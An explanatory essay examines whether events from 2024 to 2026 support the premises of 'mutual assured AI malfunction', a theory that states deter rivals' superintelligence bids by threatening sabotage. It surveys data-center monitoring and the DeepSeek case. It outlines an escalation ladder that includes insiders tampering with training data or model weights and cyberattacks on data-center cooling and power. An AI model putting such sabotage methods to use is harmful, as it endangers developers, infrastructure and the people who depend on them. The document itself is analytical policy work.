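# Whether events from 2024 to 2026 supported the premises of mutual assured AI malfunction

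## What the March 2025 proposal claims and how events can test it

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of deterrence between states that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence. According to the theory, a state that tries to gain sole control of the most powerful AI will provoke preventive sabotage by its rivals, and the prospect of this discourages the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a national security paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, introduced the theory in March 2025. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking one another because each could destroy the other in retaliation.

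Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. When the paper came out, Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. Their strategy has three parts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*: deterrence, nonproliferation (keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists), and competitiveness (using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces).

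Schmidt has given the reasoning in a blunter form. In a speech that Fortune (2025) reported in June of that year, he imagined a competitor about six months behind the United States in AI. In most contests a gap of six months would be tolerable. But if progress steepens sharply past some level of capability, the follower never catches up, and its leaders would have to consider bombing the leader's data centers before the gap becomes permanent. (Fortune traces the doctrine to a 2021 book by Schmidt, Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher, whereas the 2025 paper's authors present the concept as new.)

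### Why a rival's success would threaten survival

"Superintelligence Strategy" defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that builds it could overpower its rivals if it keeps control of the system, but if it loses control, the system endangers everybody, including those rivals. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, and they don't need to know beforehand which one will occur.

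*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), gives the fullest explanation of why one technology could be enough to overpower a nuclear-armed state. They expect "superweapons", such as missile shields good enough to blunt a nuclear attack, new kinds of drones and comprehensively destructive cyberweapons. They put more weight on speed than on any one weapon, because a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. They think promises of peaceful use would not help much, since Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American one. A state could gain this lead quickly through what they call intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build their successors through fully autonomous research.

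*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the main reason to doubt that such a lead would cancel a nuclear arsenal. A state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and an attempt to disable all of its missiles at once would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation. Delaney still thinks it likely that China would expect to lose its standing as a great power. That expectation matters for MAIM even if it is mistaken, because a government's motive for sabotage depends on what it expects to lose. A government that wrongly felt safe would have no such motive.

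### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues call any act that degrades or disables a rival's AI project a maiming attack. They rank the options on an escalation ladder, from least to most hostile.

Espionage is the lowest rung. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building, where, and how far it has got. This doesn't damage the project, but the higher rungs depend on it because saboteurs have to know what to target. The next rung is covert sabotage. A recruited or blackmailed insider might tamper with training data or a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or hackers might quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares this with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

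Overt cyberattacks are one rung higher. The attacker might target a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant, and the victim knows at once that it has been attacked, though perhaps not by whom. Physical strikes on data centers are the next rung, which "Superintelligence Strategy" describes as a last resort and probably unnecessary. The top rung is wider conflict, in which a state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI.

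Delaney's own list extends to more severe attacks, including assassinations of leading researchers, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and a high-altitude nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the United States. He expects the likelihood of an attack to fall steeply as its severity rises. One of his reasons, specific to China, is that Washington apparently has no way to tell that an incoming Chinese long-range missile is non-nuclear, so a conventional attack on an American data center might look like the start of a nuclear war.

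The lower rungs overlap with things states already do to each other. Governments spied on foreign technology companies long before anyone worried about superintelligence, so a case of espionage does little to distinguish MAIM from ordinary rivalry. A strike on a data center to stop an AI project, however, would be hard to explain without MAIM.

The argument that the threat is already in force rests mainly on the claim that attackers have the advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. They add that security at most AI companies is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of this, but only by spending time and money that it would otherwise put into the race. The March paper's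 abstract concludes from the relative ease of sabotage that MAIM "already describes" the situation of the AI superpowers. That makes the theory a claim about 2025 as well as a forecast about some future crisis, so evidence from 2025 can contradict it.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Under MAD, each side keeps enough protected weapons to destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. The threatened retaliation follows an attack, so if anyone has to carry it out, deterrence has already failed. Under MAIM, a state disrupts its rival's AI project because it considers the project dangerous, even if the rival has not attacked anyone.

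Much of the early criticism of MAIM argued that it falls short of MAD, for example because a victim of sabotage may be unable to tell who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is a problem for retaliation but not for disruption, because a developer that expects to lose its project has a reason for caution whether or not it could identify the saboteur. They describe the link with MAD as a "pedagogical parallel" and offer a closer analogue, the American effort to keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons. MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for most of a century, but they say MAIM would only have to hold off destabilizing AI projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

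(Strategists usually call an attack "preemptive" if it forestalls an imminent blow and "preventive" if it forestalls a more distant danger. The authors have used both words. Sabotage to keep a rival from gaining a future advantage is preventive in the usual sense.)

An attack would also mean something different for MAIM than for MAD. A nuclear strike between the superpowers would show that MAD had broken down. A single act of sabotage against a frontier AI project would support one part of MAIM, by showing that a state was willing to carry out the threat, and count against another, by showing that the threat alone had not been enough. The victim's response would then matter more than the attack itself. The theory would fit well if sabotage led to negotiation, and badly if the project kept accelerating through a long campaign of sabotage.

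### A forecast and a recommendation

The March paper makes a descriptive claim and a normative claim, and Delaney notes that several responses have confused them. The descriptive claim is that rivals will threaten or carry out sabotage, so no country will develop superintelligence alone. The normative claim is that states should maintain this balance because it is the safest available path. Delaney describes the hoped-for outcome as the United States and China raising their AI capabilities slowly and together, with the threat of sabotage still in place.

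A person can accept either claim and reject the other. They might expect the superpowers to sabotage each other's projects but think this a disaster, or welcome the balance but doubt that it will ever arise. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), for instance, describes MAIM as a regime that the major powers have an interest in setting up, which suggests that they have not done so yet.

The recommendations that go with the normative claim include agreed escalation ladders, talks about which AI activities are unacceptable, inspection of data centers, and building data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Whether these recommendations are wise depends on questions like how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe if they get more time, and how much worse or better a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the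 United States. Events from 2024 to 2026 could not settle those questions, so they are mostly evidence for or against the descriptive claim.

The descriptive claim also changes from one statement to another. The abstract describes MAIM in the present tense, but the paper's question-and-answer section says that it "may soon exist". In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that states have an impulse toward sabotage, which the right stabilizing measures could turn into a deterrence framework called MAIM. The lack of any stable deterrence in 2025 is a serious objection to the March wording, but not to the September wording, which depends on measures that nobody had yet taken. The most charitable reading of the two is that the threat of sabotage already existed in 2025 but its orderly, negotiated form did not. If so, there should be some evidence of governments worrying about a rival's AI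 projects, preparing to disrupt them, and taking account of the same danger to their own.

### Five premises and one estimate of the odds

The descriptive claim depends on five premises. The visibility premise is that each side can learn enough about the other's frontier AI projects in time to act. The red-line premise is that a rival would intervene at a recognisable point in AI development. The vulnerability premise is that a capable state can disable a frontier AI project by cyber or physical means. The threat premise is that governments find it intolerable for a rival to get close to superintelligence and are willing to sabotage the rival's project. The restraint premise is that a state facing a credible threat of sabotage holds back its own project.

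Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, derive a very similar list from the general requirements of deterrence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to frontier AI, and they regard a world of mutual sabotage as a poor substitute for one. They connect several of the premises through breakout time, the time a state needs to get from its current position to a dangerous capability. If breakout takes two months and a rival needs three to notice, decide and attack, deterrence fails even if the rival can see the project and wreck it. They also note that MAIM requires AI companies' security to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough to let rival governments look in and interfere.

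Delaney compresses the argument into three claims and puts a number on each. For simplicity he makes the United States the leader and China the saboteur, though he notes that the roles could be reversed and that Russia might have more reason to attack, since it cannot compete in AI otherwise. His claims are:

1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By this he means that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power. His credence is about 70%.
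2. Given such an expectation, China will take maiming actions that delay American AI development by at least six months. His credence is about 60%.
3. Given both, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. His credence is again about 60%.

The five premises fit these fairly well. China's expectation of disempowerment depends on visibility and on the part of the threat premise about what governments find intolerable. The sabotage claim depends on the other part, willingness to act, and on a red line and a vulnerable target. American acquiescence corresponds to the restraint premise but also depends partly on vulnerability, because a country whose data centers can survive an attack has less reason to give way.

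Multiplying the credences gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Delaney says he takes the claims as largely independent, but the multiplication is valid even if they are correlated, because the later credences already assume that the earlier claims are true.

Delaney describes his 25% estimate as the chance that MAIM dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly much longer. But he counts the sabotage claim as true only if the attacks themselves cause a six-month delay, so his definitions imply a 42% chance of that delay (0.7 × 0.6). The 25% is the chance that the delay occurs and the United States also decides to back down. A larger problem is that the calculation leaves out the case in which Washington foresees sabotage and never races. No attack would then take place and the sabotage claim would be false, yet this would be the greatest success by the proposal's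 own standards. Delaney mentions this possibility but does not add its probability to the 25%.

Changing one factor changes the product a lot. If the chance that China expects disempowerment falls from 70% to 30%, the product drops to about 11%. If either of the 60% figures falls to 30%, the product halves to about 13%. For the product to reach 50%, all three factors would have to be roughly 80%.

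One reader who commented on the original posting of Delaney's essay gave 90% for Chinese alarm and 70% for American acquiescence. The reader split the middle claim in two, giving 95% for low-level sabotage such as cyberattacks and 20% for extreme measures such as direct strikes. These figures imply about 60% for a mild form of MAIM and 13% for a severe one, though the reader wrote 17% for the severe form. The two results differ only in the severity of the sabotage, and the reader was unsure whether mild sabotage would slow the United States much. Another reader thought 70% was far too high for Chinese alarm, arguing that senior party leaders would find the scenario outlandish and that Chinese technology companies could always claim to be only slightly behind.

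### What would count as evidence

It helps to keep apart what a state could do, what it said, what it did, and what its rival did in response. Visibility and vulnerability are about ability. The threat premise is about will, and restraint is about response. A proven ability to knock out a data center is no evidence that any government wants to. For each premise, some events would be informative and others would leave it where it was:

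| Premise | Would support it | Would count against it | Would be silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | A government learns the true state of a rival's secret project in time to act | A major advance takes a rival government by surprise, or a large project stays hidden for months | Public model releases; thefts of technology with no sign that a government used them to judge progress |
| Red line | Governments name a specific activity as unacceptable, or react sharply when a rival begins it | A project passes a proposed threshold and rivals do nothing, or cannot tell that it has | General warnings about dangerous AI |
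| Vulnerability | An attack stops or seriously delays a large AI data center or training run | Operators absorb a serious attack and recover within days | Theft of data that leaves the project running |
| Threat | Officials call a rival's superintelligence intolerable and prepare or carry out sabotage for that reason | Officials treat the rival's progress as commercial competition, or help to supply it | Espionage, or hidden access to infrastructure that would be useful in any war |
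| Restraint | A state slows or limits a project because it fears sabotage | A state that believes in the threat speeds up anyway | A slowdown from high costs, chip shortages or domestic safety concerns |

The public record offers the least evidence on visibility, the premise that states can see how far rivals' AI projects have advanced. Successful spying tends to stay secret, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence. A government publicly misjudging a rival would be stronger evidence. Supporters and critics agree that the theory depends on this premise, but *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges.

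Evidence from other conflicts is most useful for testing the vulnerability premise. Fire, blast and loss of power affect a data center in the same way whoever causes them, so an attack in another region can show how much damage is possible and how fast operators recover. The attacker's motive does not generalize in the same way. Barnett and Scher also ask whether sabotage would work repeatedly, which a single attack cannot show. Defenders learn, and the stock of usable methods may shrink toward zero. If frontier projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, MAIM would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which *Against racing to AGI* warns would be dangerously unstable. Partial failure of the vulnerability premise would therefore not refute MAIM, but would leave it dependent on more escalatory actions that governments are much less willing to take.

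On the threat premise, some critics doubt that governments have the foresight to contemplate sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on foreign AI companies and prepare attacks on data centers, since such work is their job even when the stakes are low. That is plausible, but it also makes spying and preparation weak evidence of fear, because the agencies would have done the same without it. To support the threat premise, an act of sabotage or a plan for one needs some link to the rival's AI progress: a statement of purpose, a choice of target that makes little sense otherwise, or timing that follows an advance in AI.

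Red lines do not need great precision. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that ambiguous threats can deter and that a first, limited act of sabotage can show a rival where the line is. The absence of a published threshold is therefore only mild evidence against the premise, but a clear crossing of a red line that drew no reaction would be much stronger evidence.

The restraint premise is the most at risk of becoming impossible to refute. Critics doubt that threats of sabotage are credible or severe enough to stop a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if the state races on, because it would have to spend resources on protecting its data centers and might avoid the riskiest methods. They add that a state that hardens its projects and ignores demands for transparency would confirm its belligerent intentions and justify sterner steps. These are reasonable points about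 policy, but if slowing down, hardening data centers and racing ahead all count as evidence for the theory, nothing a state does can count against it. It is better to test the stronger claim from March 2025, that the threat restrains the bid for dominance. By that test, a government that hardens its data centers and keeps accelerating has taken the threat seriously and decided not to give way.

### Why quiet years are hard to interpret

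The argument is about what states will do when a rival nears superintelligence. If no rival has come near, both supporters and opponents of the theory should expect a period without sabotage. The absence of known sabotage could also mean that deterrence worked or that sabotage stayed secret. If deterrence worked, though, AI projects should have slowed down or stayed within limits. If they sped ahead and no sabotage came to light, successful deterrence is ruled out as an explanation, and the main question is how close any project came to the point that would provoke sabotage.

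How strongly a lack of publicly known sabotage counts against the theory depends on how likely it is that a state has come close enough to superintelligence to provoke it. Suppose a person gives the theory a 50% chance of being true. Suppose also that if it is true and a state has come that close, there is a 50% chance that sabotage follows and becomes public, and that otherwise no sabotage becomes public. If the person thinks there is only a 10% chance that a state has come that close, seeing no sabotage should lower their confidence in the theory from 50% to about 49%. If they think the chance is 80%, their confidence should fall to about 38%.

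A commenter on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter relays the writer Robert Wright's argument that, given current AI projections, a rational adversary should already be sabotaging American projects, and arguably should have begun a year earlier. If a small lead can grow into a permanent one, waiting for proof is dangerous. The commenter also asks whether the apparent lack of sabotage means that America's adversaries expect espionage to keep them competitive. Delaney lists the same possibility among his reasons for doubting that China would attack. A government that expects to copy each advance within months has no need for sabotage, however close superintelligence is.

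Events can test some of the premises more fully than others while superintelligence is still some way off. Governments can reveal what they know about each other's projects, attacks can show how fragile data centers are, and officials can say what they would find intolerable. Restraint in the face of a real threat is harder to observe early, because a state must first be close to something worth giving up. The premise that states can see each other's progress is especially important, because a government that cannot tell how far its rival has got cannot know whether it is time to intervene.

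## Whether each side could see the other's AI projects

A government that wants to stop a rival's AI project in time has to know where the chips are, how good the models are, and what the developers plan to do with them. Between 2024 and 2026 outsiders became fairly good at finding and measuring data centers, at least American ones. They could also test any model that a company released. They had much less evidence about unreleased models, and even less about what developers would do next.

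### Data centers and chips

Much of the public knowledge of AI data centers comes from the research organization Epoch AI. It opened a database of the largest sites in November 2025 because, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), their true capacity had been unclear until then. A year later it was tracking 99 sites. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, could supply its computers with 1,246 megawatts, more than a mid-sized city uses.

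The method, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, starts with news reports, company announcements and satellite photographs of cleared land. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually has to stand outside the building or on its roof. This equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Researchers count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and convert that into the power available to the computers inside. They then infer the type of chip from the owner's known purchases and the building's opening date, and calculate how many such chips the power could run. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak performance.

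American law makes data centers much easier for outsiders to study. Developers normally need an air quality permit for diesel generators, and local governments often post the applications online, with the number and size of the generators and sometimes blueprints. Epoch AI found six sources on the power capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

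Based on manufacturers' specifications, a site's true cooling capacity could be double or half the estimate. The errors appear smaller in practice. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure, though the group had tuned the model partly on the same data. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size.

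Coverage is a bigger limitation. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The rest includes many sites below 100 megawatts and some with no outdoor equipment that would identify them. A standard Amazon data center has no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

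Chinese intelligence agencies can read all of this for free, and they also have their own satellites. The visibility premise therefore seems to hold for China on the location and size of the main American sites.

The United States has more difficulty seeing China's AI projects. Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database in September 2026 were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of the same data, attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites official Chinese figures that give some idea of what is missing. China already had 633 large data centers and 60 "intelligent computing" centers in 2023, according to those figures.

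Finding China's AI data centers is much easier than independently checking what they contain. Strider, a private intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, published a report in 2025 that listed the addresses, operating status, capacity and main backers of 207 Chinese AI data centers, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Chinese press also writes openly about who builds where. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026), for example, names Alibaba, Huawei, Apple and DeepSeek among the companies with computing facilities in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia.

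Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a building-by-building history of a Huawei campus in the same region, illustrates the work involved. Bulldozers began clearing the land in October 2023. Epoch AI judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because it looked complete and colored streaks in the satellite image showed that some cooling fans were spinning. In March 2026 analysts saw water vapor above that building but none above its neighbor, where a crane was still standing, and concluded that the neighbor was not yet at full capacity. By August the campus had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the campus's computing capacity at just 7% of Colossus 2's.

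Satellite images show a data center's fans but not its chips, however, so estimates of its computing power depend on inferences about which chips it uses. Horinger has 170 megawatts for its computers. An Alibaba campus at Zhangbei, near Beijing, has 169 megawatts, but Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) credits it with only 32,000 H100-equivalents. The difference arises because Alibaba is inferred to use the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls, while Huawei uses its own Ascend chips. If that inference is wrong, the estimate of computing power could be off by a factor of two or more, even if the estimate of electrical power is exact.

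ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* approaches the problem from the other end, by adding up every route through which Chinese companies obtain computing power. ChinaTalk is a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Its total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million:

| Route | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign chipmakers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
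| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The first three rows cover the chips inside China, which total about 1.8 million. Epoch AI puts a campus owned by the data center company VNET at 123,000 chips. Together, that campus, Horinger and Zhangbei would account for only about 13% of the chips inside China.

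The estimate is least certain for smuggling and remote access, where the people involved have reasons to hide. ChinaTalk raised its central estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single alleged plot, in which executives of the server maker Supermicro sold $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light, and Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. ChinaTalk also asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their capacity serves Chinese firms remotely, and none would say.

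Official statistics don't settle how much AI computing power China has. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an official total of 788 exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second) for June 2025 and a forecast from the research firm IDC of 1,037 by the end of that year. A reader of the ChinaTalk estimate pointed to a Chinese government speech that gave a year-end figure of 1,590. The two official figures may count different things. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated their Chinese data as a lower bound and left China out of their chart of planned expansion because they knew too little about its plans.

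Whether this estimate is precise enough for MAIM depends on what Washington needs to know. ChinaTalk compares its total with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers have produced worldwide. Even the top of its range is less than a quarter of that, so the United States can be confident that China has not secretly amassed the larger stock of chips. But the range spans 3 million H100-equivalents, about twice the capacity of Colossus 2. The estimate could therefore miss a project as large as any in the world, provided its chips were spread over many buildings or rented abroad. American agencies presumably know more than newsletters and research groups do, but the next case gives some reason not to assume that they know much more.

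### The DeepSeek surprise

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in written steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of "reasoning" model only four months earlier, with o1-preview. R1 performed at a similar level, and DeepSeek released it for free and appeared to have trained it cheaply. Nvidia's market value briefly fell by about $600 billion as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek Upends AI Competition*.

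*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in the national security publication The Cipher Brief, reports that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by what DeepSeek had achieved. It infers that the intelligence agencies had not warned them.

Yet DeepSeek had hidden very little. Chinese media profiled the company in detail in 2023, when it was founded, and described its aim of building artificial general intelligence. According to S&P Global, DeepSeek released a code-writing model in November 2023 that drew some notice in Europe and the United States, and a language model in May 2024, V2, whose design cut the cost of training. The clearest warning came in November 2024, two months before R1, when DeepSeek released a public preview of its reasoning model with a limit of 50 messages a day. *Reasoning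 Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported at the time that the preview performed comparably to o1-preview. In a LessWrong forum discussion that month, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding* (2024), one participant said they were not really familiar with the company, and another replied that it had been the best Chinese research group for at least a year.

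Some people in government had noticed DeepSeek. The Cipher Brief mentions reports that Pentagon employees were using its chatbot as early as the fall of 2024. Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with the military and intelligence agencies, said at a June 2025 conference covered by The Washington Times that OpenAI had briefed officials, including some at the National Security Council, before releasing its first reasoning model. The company told them it thought it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up five months later, within the forecast range, but OpenAI was surprised that a Chinese laboratory did so before any other American one.

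Washington's surprise at DeepSeek seems to have come much more from overlooking available information than from failing to collect it. *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), submitted to a House subcommittee in April 2025, made that case. DeepSeek's research was public and its dependence on American chips was known, but the government had too few people who could judge what the research meant. As a result, Washington's first reaction relied on DeepSeek's own account of its capabilities. Fist compared this with 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than Washington had expected. This conclusion is provisional because the intelligence agencies' assessments are classified. The agencies may have written a warning that no senior official read, though that would also be a failure of attention.

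Even after the release, outsiders disagreed about how many chips DeepSeek had. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, said that the company had 50,000 advanced chips. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek The View from China*, a participant in a Chinese discussion called this "definitely not reality" and gave a figure of 10,000 older A100 chips and perhaps 3,000 newer H800s. A disagreement by a factor of about four would be serious if a coming crisis depended on the size of a rival's project.

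The episode counts against the visibility premise, but less heavily than the stock market's reaction might suggest. Fist judged DeepSeek's best work to be about eight months behind the best American work. MAIM requires governments to notice a rival that is pulling ahead, and they might watch such a rival more closely than they watched a hedge fund's research laboratory. But DeepSeek published its methods and released its models for free, and a project that a state was trying to conceal would leave fewer clues.

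### Released and unreleased models

Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their models. Anyone with enough hardware can then run a model, test it on dangerous tasks and examine how it works, without relying on the developer's word. This is very useful to American intelligence. But Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec points out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that China also operates models that are not publicly available, and that outsiders have little idea how good those are.

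Estimates of the gap between the two countries in 2026 have the same problem. The same Cipher Brief article puts Chinese open models three to six months behind the best American ones, and cites a broader estimate from Epoch AI of closer to seven months. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China and a group of countries around the G7 "at parity" in AI models, but judges the G7 group dominant in chips and cloud computing. These estimates must differ partly because they measure different things. A country can be a few months behind on benchmarks and still be roughly at parity in commercial competition.

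The gap between released models can be very different from the gap between laboratories. OpenAI announced o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's preview followed about ten weeks later. A participant in the LessWrong discussion counted instead from the summer of 2023, when OpenAI had reportedly made the underlying breakthrough, then known as Q*, which put DeepSeek almost a year and a half behind. The reporting on Q* was sketchy, so the second figure is rough, but it still shows how much public releases can understate a leader's advantage.

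This matters more to Beijing than to Washington. If the United States is ahead, China would have to decide whether to intervene, and the most important evidence would be about models that American companies have built but not released. Chinese openness does not help China get that evidence. The Mulligan episode suggests that even American officials learned how far ahead OpenAI was by asking the company.

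In an August 2025 critique of MAIM in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that China can nevertheless spy on American AI projects more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones. He argues that security at American laboratories is lax, that an open society gives spies more room to work, and that Chinese companies are closer to their government and harder to infiltrate. If he is right, Beijing may be able to learn about unreleased American models through espionage, while Washington can inspect the models that Chinese companies release openly. What Chinese agencies know about unreleased American models is secret, so the most important part of the visibility premise is also the hardest to test.

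### What a project will do next

Data centers take so long to build that rivals would have many months to watch any country put up one on the scale of Colossus 2. At Horinger, the first building opened 20 months after the land was cleared.

Observers can learn little from a data center's construction about how a company will use it. Epoch AI often cannot tell who rents a given data center, or what share of it, because contracts between AI developers and cloud companies tend to be secret. A company can also use the same chips to answer customers' questions one week and run experiments the next. Intelligence recursion, the fully autonomous AI research that the MAIM proposal treats as its main danger sign, might begin in data centers that had stood for years, with no change visible from outside.

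Outsiders depend on statements and leaks to learn what AI developers intend. American executives are unusually open about their plans. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI on the advantages of letting AI do AI research, and conclude that most frontier companies are planning for such a recursion. Beijing can learn from these statements what the companies plan, but not when it will happen. Arnold observes that Chinese laboratories describe their goals in terms of national strategy, such as China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030.

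Press reports give some information about Chinese projects. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes reported plans for a one-gigawatt site and notes that Huawei could not fill such an order from existing stock. A project of that size would therefore be visible in factories before construction was visible at the site. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* analyzes a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing infrastructure and training in detail. This material is useful, but it reached the public by luck. Plans also change. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, so anyone relying on the permits would have expected that phase too soon.

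### Arnold's four problems

Arnold argues that states watching each other's AI projects can make two kinds of error. In a false alarm, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare to sabotage a bid for superintelligence, when China is only setting up a national cloud service. In a missed threat, American spies might overlook a powerful new model architecture, letting China reach superintelligence unopposed. A government that fears missing a real threat will tolerate more false alarms. Arnold thinks four features of AI make both errors likely.

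Computing power, chips and data centers, which the MAIM proposal emphasizes, may be poor guides to a rival's progress. New algorithms, new architectures and more efficient use of data can matter as much, and satellites cannot detect them. Arnold cites R1 as an example, but figures from 2026 support him more strongly. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That is a sevenfold American advantage, yet China's released models are estimated to be three to seven months behind. This is partly because Chinese companies rent chips abroad and American companies use many of theirs to serve customers. Still, an analyst who judged Chinese models by the number of chips in China would have badly underestimated them.

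Arnold also worries about speed. If progress comes in bursts, a laboratory might go from an ordinary position to a decisive one before its rivals have gathered and interpreted the evidence. Because both sides would know this, a government that believed its rival might attack on suspicion would have a reason to attack first, and so would the rival. No event from 2024 to 2026 tested this directly, but the DeepSeek case is discouraging. Two months passed between a public demonstration of the model and the surprise in Washington, even though nobody was trying to deceive anyone.

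The evidence on decentralization is more favorable to the MAIM proposal. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, often with several sites each, plus a few in Europe, and doubts that any intelligence service could follow them all. But Epoch AI found that five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so a rival could learn a lot by monitoring those five and their largest tenants. Monitoring would become harder if developers learned to train models across many smaller sites. The MAIM proposal says AI-assisted verification should help in that case, but Arnold objects that the tools might not exist until after the dangerous period has begun.

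Finally, Arnold argues that spying which reveals a rival's progress can also supply the secrets needed to catch up, so the victim can't tell monitoring from theft. A state that feared sabotage would have strong reason to tighten its secrecy and spread false information understating its progress. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some spying because it stabilized the nuclear balance, but Arnold thinks it is unclear whether the United States and China would do the same. He still calls MAIM a necessary starting point, and asks for a wider set of indicators and clear thresholds for action.

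### Whether the reply rescues the premise

Hendrycks and Khoja answered Arnold in September 2025. They agree that poor observability and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, and that states might escalate early or by mistake as a result. But they argue that this is not an objection to MAIM, because any race to superintelligence would have the same problem, and MAIM's proposals for talks, transparency and agreed limits would make it less severe.

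This reply defends the policy well. If two nervous states will be watching each other anyway and can't see each other's AI projects clearly, a plan to improve their view is better than none, and a critic should compare MAIM with the race that would happen without it.

It gives much less support to the claim that the threat of sabotage already restrains states. Such a threat works only if racing makes an attack more likely than holding back does. Suppose a rival would recognize and attack a real bid for superintelligence 80% of the time, and would mistake ordinary work for such a bid and attack it 10% of the time. Racing then adds 70 percentage points to the chance of an attack. If poor visibility changes those figures to 50% and 40%, racing adds only 10 points, and the threat gives a government little reason to hold back. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. Poor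 visibility might leave the amount of sabotage about the same while removing most of its deterrent effect.

Accepting this reply means giving up the premise in the form that MAIM needs. A bleaker prediction remains, that frightened states will sabotage one another's AI projects on bad evidence, and governments would still have to develop better ways to see those projects.

### Verification in 2026

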